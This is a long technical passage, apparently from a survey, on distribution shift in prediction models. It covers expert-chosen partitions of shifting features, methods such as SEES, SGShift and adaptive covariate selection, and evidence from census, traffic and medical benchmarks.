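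A further comparison shows how much preserving the habitat helps. Gao and colleagues raised the score from 30.2 without alterations to 34.7 by pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera, and to 36.5 by using only backgrounds from suitable cameras. The corresponding scores for birds were 27.8, 33.7 and 37.8. Most of the gain therefore came from breaking the link with irrelevant backgrounds, but preserving the useful part of the background added 1.8 points for animals and 4.1 for birds. Discarding the habitat does the same kind of harm as dropping age in the hospital example.

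Gao and colleagues also explain why more photographs from the same cameras don't solve the problem. With few cameras, some irrelevant details correlate with the habitats by chance, and extra photographs from those cameras contain the same correlations. They analyse a linear model with unlimited data from each environment. Suppose that there are 200 training environments, and that 5 useful and 500 irrelevant features differ between environments, with ten times as much variance between environments as within them. Their bounds then imply that, without alterations, the expected excess error is at least 60% of that of a model that ignores all 505 features. With targeted alterations, it is at most 6%.

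The advantage was smaller when training started from CLIP, a large model already trained on images and text. On the tumour slides, CLIP scored 96.0% without the colour changes and 97.1% with them. Pretraining had already improved robustness more than expert knowledge did in the original model. On the wildlife photographs, the gain was 2 points, from 43.5 to 45.5.

### How often the experts are right

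In the simulated diagnoses, the researchers knew the true diagram because they had written it. Gao and colleagues themselves chose which features to alter, in tasks where the nuisance was well understood. These experiments show that good knowledge helps, but not how often a hospital's staff would supply it. Few studies have measured this directly.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) come closest to such an experiment in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*. They gave 20 participants descriptions of eight variables from a standard diagram of lung disease and asked about the causal relation between pairs of variables. Participants largely agreed on some pairs, but their answers were scattered on others. Some were confident about nearly everything. When people disagree about a link, at least some of them must be wrong, but the error rate can't be calculated from the spread of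 answers, and confident participants aren't necessarily accurate.

Even a low error rate on individual pairs of variables could leave a mistake in most diagrams. Eight variables form 28 pairs, and an expert with an independent 90% chance of being right about each pair would get all 28 right only 5% of the time. With the same accuracy for each feature, a list of which of eight features shift would be entirely correct 43% of the time.

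*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) explains that an arrow in a causal diagram only allows for an influence, while a missing arrow rules one out. Forgetting an arrow from $S$ therefore amounts to calling a shifting feature stable, the mistake that biased the estimates in the previous section. *Building causal models in pain research* (De Paepe, Gibby and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to collecting diagrams from people. Eight researchers began with every possible forward arrow and removed those they found implausible, keeping any they were unsure about. Seven people with chronic pain contributed further factors in a separate workshop, and published studies supplied a third diagram. However, the extra arrows kept under this cautious rule can make a surgery estimator impossible to calculate.

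Experts may also misunderstand the task. *DoWhy* (2021), which describes a software library for causal analysis, reports that domain experts sometimes confuse correlation with causation and that it is often hard to get diagrams from them. Interpreting what people say in their own words introduces more error. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* cites a study that measured agreement between coders, though not the accuracy of the people whose words they coded. When one coder found a link between two factors, another found it 77% of the time.

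Published studies give little reassurance that researchers choose variables reliably. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* examined 72 causal diagrams. Only 15% were reported to have involved experts, and 70% gave no justification for the arrows. In 54% of cases, the variables researchers adjusted for did not match their diagram, often because data were missing. *Let's DAG in*, an article on behavioural ecology, describes a project in which 174 research teams analysed the same two datasets and reached strikingly different results, some with opposite signs. A main reason was that the teams chose different variables. They were choosing what to include in a statistical model, not predicting what would shift, so this is only indirect evidence about partitions.

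Many studies of expert input avoid the question by simulating the expert. In the main comparison in *Incorporating Expert Knowledge into Bayesian Causal Discovery* (2025), the simulated expert is 90% reliable. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) also fixes the share of correct answers in advance, but its expert makes a realistic mistake as well. It treats an indirect influence as a direct link, as a doctor might who knows that smoking leads to breathlessness but doesn't separate out the diseases in between. In *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026), 40 well-chosen questions greatly reduced the uncertainty about a network of 11 variables, but the simulated expert took its answers from the same reference network that the researchers treated as the truth.

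Such simulations can still test how an expert's mistakes affect a method. *Causal Preference Elicitation* was robust to experts who were noisier than assumed, favoured one direction or often abstained. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) learns from examples when to trust the expert and when to trust an algorithm. It identified the strong and weak subjects of almost every simulated expert, while a rule that trusted the expert at a constant rate never did. A hospital could use this approach only if it had past cases in which somebody had checked the expert's answers.

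### Language models in the expert's place

A language model can answer thousands of questions about causes at little cost. *Can large language models build causal graphs?* (2023), an early test, found that GPT-3's accuracy in confirming links between medical variables depended on the wording of the question, and recommended that experts check the answers. GPT-3 is several generations old, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current models.

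Later systems use language models in more elaborate ways. In *Step-by-Step Causality* (2026), a model answers yes-or-no questions about pairs of variables in the role of several specialists, such as a statistician. In *Causal Ensemble Agent* (2026), a model rates the algorithms instead. For each possible link, it is given the algorithms that support the link and assigns each one a weight from 0 to 10, based on the meaning of the variables and the type of data. Lin and colleagues recommend treating language models as imperfect experts whose answers complement those of people.

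*What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tests this kind of knowledge under covariate shift. Its method, LoID, extracts a language model's prior beliefs about how features relate to the label and uses them to steer a predictor trained on shifted data. Results on the 15 datasets varied by subject. LoID closed 94% of the performance gap due to the shift for predicting concrete strength, 84% for predicting income and 46% for diagnosing chronic kidney disease. It worked less well where the relations depended on context, on people's behaviour or on the particular dataset.

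The language model in this test supplied relations between features and the label, not a list of the features that would shift. Some of the datasets are also well-known public benchmarks that may have been in its training data. The results are still informative about how a hospital could divide the work between a language model and its staff. The effect of age on heart disease is general knowledge of the kind that LoID used well, whereas a hospital's rules for ordering tests are local, and its staff are more likely to know them.

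## Simulations and benchmarks in which data test or choose the partition

Hospital staff can be wrong about what differs at another hospital, and sometimes there is nobody to ask. An analyst can use the two hospitals' records to check a declared partition or, if there is none, to search for a set of features that would explain the difference between the hospitals.

Unlabeled inputs from the second hospital are enough to test a claim about the features alone. Testing a claim about how features relate to illness requires outcomes from that hospital, or an assumption strong enough to replace them. Some searches also need data from several training environments, because they use past changes to identify which features are reliable.

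### Comparing the features within groups

Suppose the staff declare that only age shifts, but 40% of older patients at the second hospital have high blood pressure, compared with 80% at the first. With 100 records from each hospital, the data include about 20 older patients from the first and 60 from the second. The expected difference is 3.7 standard errors, so a test at the usual 5% level would nearly always detect it. If the second hospital's share were 70%, the test would detect the difference only about 15% of the time with 100 records from each hospital, and 84% of the time with 1,000. This smaller difference would still bias the age-weighted illness rate by 2.4 percentage points, so passing the test with few records is weak evidence for a partition.

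Comparing each feature's overall distribution can lead an analyst to list too many shifted features or too few. When only the age mix shifts, the analyst would wrongly add blood pressure, as the earlier example showed, but this mistake is harmless. Under reading (B), blood pressure keeps its overall frequency while its relation to age changes. The analyst would then list only age, and weighting by age would overestimate the illness rate by 7 points.

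Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye proposed conditional distribution tests in *Feature Shift Detection* (2020), which Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, cite as a way to identify which variables have shifted. One conditional comparison suits subcovariate shift especially well. Let $x_j$ be one feature and $x_{-j}$ all the others. Then

$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}=\frac{q(x_{-j})}{p(x_{-j})}\cdot\frac{q(x_j\mid x_{-j})}{p(x_j\mid x_{-j})}.$$

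If the last fraction is 1 everywhere, the density ratio doesn't depend on $x_j$. The converse follows from Tasche's result on density ratios. So when every combination of feature values can occur, the smallest set of features that explains the change in the inputs consists of exactly those whose distribution given all the others has changed. In the running example, the comparison correctly picks out age, because the share of older patients among those with high blood pressure rises from 33% to 75%, while the distribution of blood pressure given age stays the same.

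This comparison fails when one feature determines another. If the records contain both age and year of birth, each determines the other, so neither appears to have changed. The comparison also requires a model of each feature given all the others, which can be as hard to estimate as the full density ratio. Checking a declared partition is easier because the analyst only compares the stable features among patients with the same $Z$.

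Comparing the label's relation to one feature at a time is just as risky. Lyu and colleagues warn that this can produce spurious changes when features are correlated. In the earlier example, the illness rate among patients with high blood pressure rose only because the age mix changed.

### A test that uses some outcomes

Qiu and colleagues propose a specification test for an analyst who has some labeled records from the target. It compares two estimates of the same risk. The first, $\hat r_0$, is the average loss over the target's own records and requires no assumption about the source. The second, $\hat r$, is their efficient estimate, which also uses the source records in the way that the declared partition allows. If the declaration is right, both estimates approach the true risk, and the variance of their difference equals the difference of their variances. With standard errors $s_0$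 and $s$, the statistic

$$\frac{\hat r-\hat r_0}{\sqrt{s_0^2-s^2}}$$

therefore has approximately a standard normal distribution in large samples.

In the earlier case with 100 labeled records from the second hospital and 900 from the first, the two estimates of the illness rate had standard errors of 5.0 and 3.5 percentage points. The difference between them therefore has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the test rejects the partition when they differ by more than about 7 points. If 40% of the second hospital's older patients again have high blood pressure, instead of 80%, the efficient estimate averages about 54%, compared with a true rate of 46.8%, and the test rejects the partition only about half of the time. Comparing blood pressure within age groups on the same records would almost always reveal the mistake. But outcomes can also reveal a change in patients' risks, which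 the features may not show at all.

Qiu and colleagues warn that their test may have little power because it uses only one loss. Errors in a partition can cancel out when measured by that loss. Suppose high blood pressure falls from 80% to 70% among older patients and from 40% to 10% among younger ones. The error rate of the model that uses the four true risks stays at 18%, because the model gets worse for older patients and better for younger ones. With the same 900 and 100 records, the efficient estimate would average 18.5%, which is too close to 18% for the test to detect the difference. The same false partition would make the estimated illness rate 4 percentage points too high.

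They therefore present the procedure as a test of whether the estimate converges to the true risk, which can happen even when the declaration is false. In one of their simulations, the estimate of a predictor's squared error appeared consistent even though the method wrongly assumed that source and target had the same feature distribution. This may be enough for an analyst who needs only that one risk, but not for one who wants to reuse the partition for other purposes.

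Falsely declaring that the populations share a distribution can do more damage if they overlap only partly. The fitted regressions then have to extrapolate to kinds of patients missing from some of the data, and the estimate may diverge as the sample grows. Extreme predictions reveal this problem only some of the time. If an analyst wants to use the data to choose which distributions the populations share, Qiu and colleagues suggest making that choice on one part of the records and estimating the risk on the rest.

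### Searching for the shifting features without outcomes

Chen and colleagues designed a method called SEES to find the shifting features from unlabeled target data, when the label may have moved with them. This is the sparse joint shift described earlier. SEES looks for weights that make the source's features resemble the target's:

$$\min_w\;D\Big(q(x),\;\sum_y w(x,y)\,p(x,y)\Big),$$

where $D$ measures the distance between two distributions and $w$ can depend on the label and at most $m$ features. The fitted weights then give an estimate of the model's accuracy at the target, and the features they depend on serve as the explanation of the shift.

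An analyst can infer the labels from the remaining features. In the earlier example of the prevention programme, the share of older patients with high blood pressure fell from 80% to 62%. An analyst who knows that age is the shifting feature can infer from this fall that 41% of older patients are ill.

The problem is harder when the analyst doesn't know which feature shifted. Suppose the share of older patients rises from 20% to 25% and nothing else changes, so that 34% of patients fall ill. The same distribution of age and blood pressure would result if blood pressure had shifted together with the label. The weights would then be 1.30 for ill and 0.78 for healthy patients with high blood pressure, and 1.64 and 0.86 for those with normal blood pressure, and 42% of patients would fall ill. If only age and blood pressure are recorded, no amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the two explanations.

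Chen and colleagues' identifiability condition excludes such cases. For any two candidate sets of shifting features, the features outside both sets must have linearly independent distributions across the labels, among data points with the same values for the features inside the sets. With two labels, this means the outside features must still distinguish the ill from the healthy. The example fails this condition because the candidate sets $\{\text{age}\}$ and $\{\text{blood pressure}\}$ leave no features outside.

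The algorithm has two versions. SEES-d, for discrete features, tries each candidate set and uses linear regression to fit weights that make the source match the target's frequencies of small combinations of features. These combinations include the model's own prediction, because an accurate prediction helps to distinguish the labels. Chen and colleagues prove that, with enough data and an exactly sparse shift, SEES-d finds the true set, and the error of its weights shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size. SEES-c, for continuous features, builds the weights from simple functions chosen in advance and penalises the use of many features. It can be faster but lacks this guarantee.

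A simulation on COVID-19 test records shows that marginal distributions can be a poor guide to which features shifted together with the label. Chen and colleagues kept the age distribution fixed but raised the share of positive tests from 40% to 80% among older people and from 40% to 50% among younger ones. Most of the other features changed distribution as a result, although age was the feature that had shifted jointly with the label. SEES-d still identified age. It estimated that the model's accuracy would change by 16.7 percentage points, close to the true 15.5. A method that assumes label shift estimated 26.3 points, and one that assumes covariate shift estimated 1.6.

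They also trained models on data from one US state or year and estimated their accuracy on another. The table gives the root mean square error of the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Data | SEES-c | SEES-d | Label shift method | Covariate shift method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, between states | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, between states | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
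| Insurance, between years | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The headline 66% reduction in error compares SEES-c with the covariate shift method on the insurance data. Against the better of the two competitors, SEES-c reduced the error by 44%, 37% and 19%, while SEES-d did slightly worse than the label shift method on insurance. These are useful gains in estimating accuracy, but they do not show that SEES found the right features, because the true set is unknown in these data. In the simulations, where the set was known, errors often grew as more features shifted with the label.

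### Why a good fit does not prove a partition

Tasche's main objection is that a set of shifting features can closely fit the target's feature distribution and still be the wrong set. If the weights can depend on every feature, ordinary covariate shift reproduces that distribution exactly, however the illness rate has changed. Every larger set also fits at least as well as the smaller sets it contains. The penalty in SEES-c favours small sets, but a small set that fits well can still be wrong, as the 34% and 42% explanations show.

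Tasche also objects that SEES-d is "comparing apples to pears" when it scores candidate sets, because the combinations of features it tries to match depend on the set. This doesn't matter if one of the sets fits exactly. But real shifts are rarely exactly sparse, and when they aren't, the set with the lowest score may not be the one that best matches the full feature distribution.

He suggests searching only among sets that leave out a single feature, since every smaller set is contained in one of them. This would shorten the search and make the scores easier to compare. But any two different sets of this size together include every feature, so neither Tasche's theorem nor Chen and colleagues' guarantees a unique answer. The hospital's staff would also learn very little from a list of nineteen features out of twenty.

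Lyu and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that SEES requires the remaining features to keep exactly the same distribution given the shifting features and the label. If that distribution changes slightly for one feature, the algorithm could infer a change in illness that never happened.

### Looking for a change in the risks themselves

No choice of partition affects the assumption that patients with the same full record run the same risk at both hospitals. Lyu and colleagues' method, SGShift, looks for a small number of features that account for a change in these risks. It starts from a model $h$ trained on the source and adds a correction fitted to labeled target records:

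$$g\big(E_Q[Y\mid x]\big)=h(x)+\sum_j\delta_j x_j.$$

For a yes-or-no label, $g$ converts a probability to log-odds, and $h$ is on the same scale. The fitting procedure adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the $|\delta_j|$, which sets most of the coefficients to zero. If a new drug halved the odds of illness for patients with high blood pressure, the right correction would be −0.69 for blood pressure and zero for age.

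SGShift estimates only the change between populations, which takes fewer target records than training a separate model in each and comparing the models' predictions. Lyu and colleagues point out that the errors of two separate models accumulate, and that the difference between two noisy models may depend on many features even when the true change depends on one. A variant, SGShift-A, adds a correction shared by both populations, so that ordinary flaws in the source model aren't mistaken for a shift. Another, SGShift-K, adds *knockoffs*, synthetic copies of the features that carry no information about the label beyond what the originals carry, and selects a feature only if it clearly outperforms its copy.

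The researchers tested all this on three medical datasets, using simulated outcomes so that they knew which features' effects had changed. The table gives the area under the curve for ranking the changed features above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Few features had changed, and the source model was a different type from the one that generated the outcomes.

| Data | Best competing method | SGShift | SGShift-K |
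|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmissions | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| COVID-19 hospitalisations | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Hospital expenses | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

When more than 60% of the features had changed, SGShift-K still scored between 0.82 and 0.93, but on the COVID-19 data the basic version fell slightly behind the best competitor. On hospital expenses, SGShift-K found over half of the changed features with 100 target records and over 85% with 500, while wrongly selecting 5% of the unchanged ones.

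On these datasets with their real outcomes, correcting for fewer than a third of the features recovered 90% of the accuracy lost in the target. Weighting for covariate shift recovered at most 15%, probably in part because the samples were small. Lyu and colleagues claim only that a sparse correction can restore performance, since the real change may be more complicated. Some selections make medical sense. In the COVID-19 data, for example, the feature whose effect changed most was respiratory failure, which became a weaker predictor of hospitalisation after the Omicron variant appeared.

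SGShift cannot choose the partition. In the drug example, it should select blood pressure even if the distribution of blood pressure given age has not changed. If only the age mix shifts, it should select no features. If SGShift selects many features, that is a warning that reweighting will fail for any choice of shifting features.

### Finding feature sets that transfer

Magliacane and colleagues search for features that satisfy reading (C) without a causal diagram, by looking for a set whose relation to the label stays the same when the environment changes. Their opening example concerns three blood cell measurements in mice. The first influences the second, which influences the third, and the task is to predict the second in mice given a drug that acts on the first and third. In untreated mice, the third measurement is a better predictor than the first because its relation to the second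 is less noisy. The drug breaks that relation but not the one between the first and second, so a method that selects features by their accuracy in untreated mice can be badly wrong in treated ones.

An analyst cannot check this directly, because the measurement to predict is missing in the treated mice. Magliacane and colleagues treat the environment as one more variable, $C$, and look for a *separating set* $A$, for which

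$$Y\perp C\mid A.$$

This means that once the features in $A$ are known, the environment carries no further information about the label. The method first ranks feature sets by how well they predict the label in the source environments. A causal discovery algorithm then examines which variables are independent of each other, in the source data and in the target's inputs, and rules out sets whose predictions might not transfer.

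The method makes the strong assumptions that every independence in the data reflects the causal structure rather than a coincidence, and that independences involving the label in the source also hold in the target. However, it allows for unrecorded common causes. It also relies less on past environments than the approach of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, which can fail if the target includes a drug that nobody used in the source environments.

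Predictions from a separating set can have different squared errors in source and target, although Magliacane and colleagues state that the errors are the same. In the running example, age and blood pressure form a separating set, but the error of the correct risks is 0.135 at the first hospital and 0.128 at the second, because the second has a different mix of predictable and unpredictable patients. An analyst who finds a separating set still needs weights to estimate the error in the target.

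### Letting the target's inputs choose the features

A feature can be worth using even if its relation to the label is unstable. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study cases in which some causes of the label are missing from the records and another feature partly reveals them. In their main example,

$$Y=U+V+\varepsilon_Y,\qquad R=U-V+\varepsilon_R,$$

where $U$, $V$ and the two noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The records contain $V$ and $R$ but not $U$. For instance, $U$ might be the severity of an illness and $R$ a laboratory reading that reflects it.

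Suppose an analyst trains on data from this model. Predicting from $V$ alone gives a mean squared error of 2. With both features, the best prediction is $(3V+R)/2$, and the error falls to 1.5. If a new laboratory's readings of $R$ contain extra noise with variance $w$, the second predictor's error becomes $1.5+w/4$, so ignoring $R$ is better once $w$ exceeds 2. If extra noise in $R$ is the only possible change, the analyst can tell from the inputs whether this has happened, because the variance of $R$ minus the variance of $V$ rises from 2 to $2+w$. If $V$ becomes more variable instead, both variances rise equally and $R$ remains useful.

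Zuo and Wang's algorithm learns such rules from past environments. It pools the data from all these environments and fits one predictor for each candidate set of features. For each past environment, it then records every predictor's error and a summary of the inputs, such as their standard deviations and correlation. A decision tree or similar model learns to choose a predictor using only the summary, so in a new environment the algorithm needs only a batch of unlabeled inputs. If past and future environments come from the same distribution, the algorithm's average error approaches that of the best available rule as the number of environments and the number of records in each grow.

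They tested the algorithm on 60 environments in which either the mean of $U$ had shifted, or $V$ or $R$ had become noisier. The table gives the mean squared error over 1,000 repetitions.

| Training data | Adaptive choice | $V$ only | $V$ and $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 environments per type of shift, 100 records each | 2.11 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| Same, with shifts half as strong as in the tests | 2.10 | 3.49 | 2.33 |
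| Same, with no shifts at all | 2.42 | 3.83 | 2.42 |
| 5 records per environment and very noisy labels | 3.96 | 4.08 | 3.34 |

The algorithm doesn't need examples of shifts as strong as those in the target, but it needs past environments in which the proxy became unreliable. Without such environments, it keeps the proxy everywhere. With few records and noisy labels, it makes enough wrong choices to do worse than a fixed predictor.

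They also compared the adaptive choice with a *contextual predictor*, which lets every coefficient vary with the summary. The contextual predictor had a lower error in the first setting (1.81), but a higher error when the data contained five or more irrelevant features, and a much higher one (3.45) when training included no shifts. It has more to learn and has to extrapolate to unfamiliar environments, while the adaptive choice can do no worse than the worst of its fixed predictors.

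On the hourly bicycle rentals, with each day as an environment and four weather features, the adaptive choice had a mean squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for least squares and 30.4 for the contextual predictor. A method that accepts only invariant feature sets found none, so it predicted the average and had an error of 47.4. On census data from all US states and Puerto Rico, with log income as the label, the adaptive choice had an error of 0.614, compared with 0.617 for least squares, a difference well within the variation between groups of states. With a fixed summary instead of a learned one, the contextual predictor's error in Alaska was 24.1, compared with 0.89 for the adaptive choice and 0.78 for least squares. Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states.

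### When two different shifts leave the same inputs

Suppose the variance of the reading $R$ rises from 3 to 12 in a new environment, while the variance of $V$ and its covariance with $R$ stay the same. The cause may be a noisier laboratory instrument or greater variation in severity among patients. In Zuo and Wang's model, both cases produce the same input distribution, but the right choice of features differs. The errors below are for the two predictors trained on undisturbed data.

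| Cause of the wider readings | Error with $V$ only | Error with $V$ and $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Noisier instrument | 2 | 3.75 |
| Severity varies more | 11 | 3.75 |

Shifts in the mean cause the same problem. If the average reading rises, the patients may be sicker or the instrument may read too high, but the average outcome changes only if the patients are sicker. Zuo and Wang simulated both pairs of shifts. In each pair, the algorithm chose each feature set as often under one cause as under the other, so its error lay between those of the fixed predictors. More unlabeled records would not help, and the contextual predictor shares this limitation because it depends on the same summary.

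They prove that the means and covariances of the inputs determine the best feature set in linear models of this kind, under one condition. Shifts that change the inputs in the same way must also have the same effect on the outcome's mean and its covariance with the inputs. This condition can fail only if there is an unrecorded cause. A laboratory technician who knows whether the hospital has replaced its instrument could then supply the missing information.

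### Which mistakes leave a trace

With enough records, the second hospital's inputs reveal five of the six mistakes in the earlier table of wrong partitions, before anyone learns who fell ill.

| Mistake | Trace in the second hospital's records |
|---|---|
| Calling a shifting feature stable | High blood pressure among older patients falls from 80% to 40% |
| Naming the wrong feature | Older patients' share of those with high blood pressure rises from 33% to 75% |
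| Calling a stable feature shifting | Blood pressure given age has not changed |
| Fixing the wrong distribution | Overall high blood pressure rises from 48% to 64% |
| Splitting features that shift together | High blood pressure among older patients rises from 80% to 91% |
| Missing an unrecorded variable | None in the inputs; the illness rate is 60.4% instead of 56.4% |

Outcomes would show that an unrecorded variable had changed patients' risks, but not that the variable was smoking. The same is true of other changes in the risks, such as the squared risks in Tasche's example. SEES can infer some of these changes without outcomes, but only by assuming that the rest of the distribution stayed fixed.

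A company that sells the model to hospitals it has never worked with has no inputs or outcomes from them. It can look for features that worked well in past environments, but a new testing policy or instrument may bring a change that none of those environments included.

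## Evidence from real changes of place, time and population

So far, nearly every shift that satisfied the definition of subcovariate shift came from an invented example or an artificial split of a dataset. Records from different states, years and hospitals show how well the definition fits real shifts. If people with identical records have different risks in two places, no partition of the recorded features satisfies the definition.

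### Splitting a drop in accuracy

A model's accuracy can drop in a new place because more of the cases there are of a kind it already predicted poorly, or because the same kinds of cases turn out differently there. The size of the drop doesn't show which cause is responsible. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) separate the two in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*. Their method requires only enough labeled target records to evaluate the model, which is fewer than training a new one would require.

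Risks can only be compared on cases that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution $S$, which is dense only where source and target both are:

$$s(x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Let $\ell_P(x)$ and $\ell_Q(x)$ be the model's average loss on cases with features $x$ in the source and in the target. The change in the overall loss is then

$$E_Q[L]-E_P[L]=\big(E_S[\ell_P]-E_P[\ell_P]\big)+E_S[\ell_Q-\ell_P]+\big(E_Q[\ell_Q]-E_S[\ell_Q]\big).$$

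The middle term compares the two places on the same mix of cases, so it measures the effect of a change in $Y$ given $X$. The outer terms measure the effect of a change in $X$, first from the source to the shared mix and then from the shared mix to the target. To estimate all three, the analyst trains a classifier to tell source from target. With equal numbers of records from each, a record's weight is the predicted probability that it came from the other place. These weights never exceed 1, so no single record can dominate the estimates.

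Suppose 60% of the second hospital's patients are older, as before, but a new treatment there has cut the risk of illness for older patients with high blood pressure from 90% to 60%. The model with the four original risks still predicts illness for them, so its error rate in that group rises from 10% to 40%. In the shared mix, 36% of patients are older.

| Mix of patients | Risks | Error rate | Change |
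|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | First hospital | 18.0% | |
| Shared | First hospital | 18.0% | 0 |
| Shared | Second hospital | 26.6% | +8.6 |
| Second hospital | Second hospital | 32.4% | +5.8 |

The method attributes 60% of the rise to the changed risks and 40% to the changed age mix. But the older patients add to the error only because the new treatment has made the model worse for them. Without the treatment, the model was wrong for 18% of patients in both age groups, so the changed age mix would not have raised the error rate. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that it is somewhat arbitrary to measure one part of the feature shift with the source's risks and the other with the target's. The percentages are a useful guide, but they depend on this convention.

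As an example, Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict employment. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland. A large first term would mean that Maryland has more people of the kinds the model already found difficult, and reweighting the West Virginia data might help. A large middle term would mean that similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states, which calls for new labels or additional features. A large last term would mean that much of the drop comes from people who are rare in West Virginia, and a survey could target them.

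The formula also works with a block $Z$ in place of $X$. The middle term then measures how much the loss changes among people with the same $Z$ because their other features or outcomes have changed. This term is zero under subcovariate shift, so an analyst with some target labels can use it to check a partition. Like Qiu and colleagues' specification test, it can miss changes whose effects on the loss cancel out.

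### How often the risks change

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this decomposition to three datasets from the US census and two on traffic. They compared 22 learning algorithms with 200 settings each. The tasks were to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has recently moved or has public health insurance, whether a road accident is severe, and whether a taxi ride lasts over half an hour. The table gives the drop in accuracy of a well-tuned model made of decision trees, and the share of the drop due to changes in $Y$ given $X$. The last column shows how closely source accuracy tracked target accuracy across all algorithms and settings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

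| Task | Source → target | Drop (points) | Share from $Y$ given $X$ | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving home | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi rides | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
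| Income | Younger → older (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers picked these seven to show a range of patterns. They also report 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Changes in $Y$ given $X$ accounted for over half of the drop in 87% of these pairs, and for over 60% of the drop in 70% of them. Their introduction gives a lower figure, 80%, for the pairs in which such changes were the main cause. By either count, covariate shift usually described the large failures poorly, and subcovariate shift makes even stronger assumptions.

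The count leaves out pairs where accuracy didn't drop, so it doesn't show how often covariate shift holds overall. It also depends on which features the datasets include. The income data have nine features and the taxi data seven, so much of what affects the outcome is missing. Liu and colleagues suspect that these missing features explain most of the changes in $Y$ given $X$. They expect such changes to be less common with images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to assign the label. A hospital with detailed records may see fewer of these changes than the taxi company, but none of the five datasets is medical.

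The last row of the table is the only one with a known partition. Liu and colleagues split Californians at age 25, drew 80% of the source from the younger group and 20% from the older, and reversed the proportions in the target. Sampling by age group doesn't change the distribution within each group, so this is exactly a subcovariate shift with age group as $Z$. The decomposition correctly attributes none of the drop to changed risks. Accuracy still fell by 11.2 points, though reweighting might not recover much of that. Few people under 25 earn over $50,000, so a model that always predicts a low income is right about most of them, and older people are probably harder to predict.

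The $R^2$ column shows how useful source accuracy is for choosing a model for the target. In the two rows where the features account for most of the drop, models that did better in the source usually did better in the target too. In the other rows, source accuracy predicted target accuracy less well, and hardly at all for accidents.

### A feature missing from the records

For the move from California to Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues looked for the people whose risks had changed most. They trained one model on each place, both weighted towards the shared distribution, and fitted a small decision tree to the difference between the models' predictions. The tree identified college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. The researchers suspected that the data lacked a measure of English proficiency, because these jobs depend on communication and most people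 in Puerto Rico speak Spanish.

When Liu and colleagues added census answers about the missing variable to the features, the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and all 22 algorithms did better in Puerto Rico. The variable differed between the two places, and once the data included it, the relation between features and income was nearly the same in both, as covariate shift requires. But the same feature brought no significant improvement when the target was South Dakota, so the features that need to be included can depend on the target.

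Liu and colleagues also tried a cheaper remedy, adding 250 labeled examples from the group the tree had identified. This improved accuracy more than adding 250 random examples from Puerto Rico. They describe the case study as a heuristic illustration, and it covers only a few targets.

Changing the algorithm helped less. Methods that guard against worst-case risk did well in three of the seven settings, but did poorly in the others unless the researchers tuned them on target data. Some of these methods need the user to name groups whose proportions might change, and the researchers used sex or the hour of day without evidence that either drove the shift. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (2025), a revised version of the study, concludes that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model and its tuning mattered more than the set of distributions the method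 guarded against. These results are evidence against robust training with generic sets of distributions, but the experiments didn't test sets that an expert designed for a particular shift.

### Causal features against all features

If risks given the full record often change, they may change less given a well-chosen subset of features. This is reading (C). The usual candidates for the subset are the causes of the label. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the idea in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 prediction tasks on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen of the tasks came from *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023).

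Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research, government sources and the advice of a medical practitioner. They called a feature *causal* if it almost certainly influences the label and it is hard to argue that the label influences it. The broader set of *arguably causal* features also included those whose influence on the label is plausible but uncertain, and those that both influence the label and are influenced by it. *Anti-causal* features are effects of the label. For diabetes, the causal features included education and past smoking. Obesity was only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

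They trained on some groups of people and tested on another. Few features met the strict standard, as five of the tasks illustrate.

| Task | Held-out group | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | No high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 |
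| Death in intensive care | Insured through Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the training groups and the held-out group. Models that used the arguably causal features came next, and those that used only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone.

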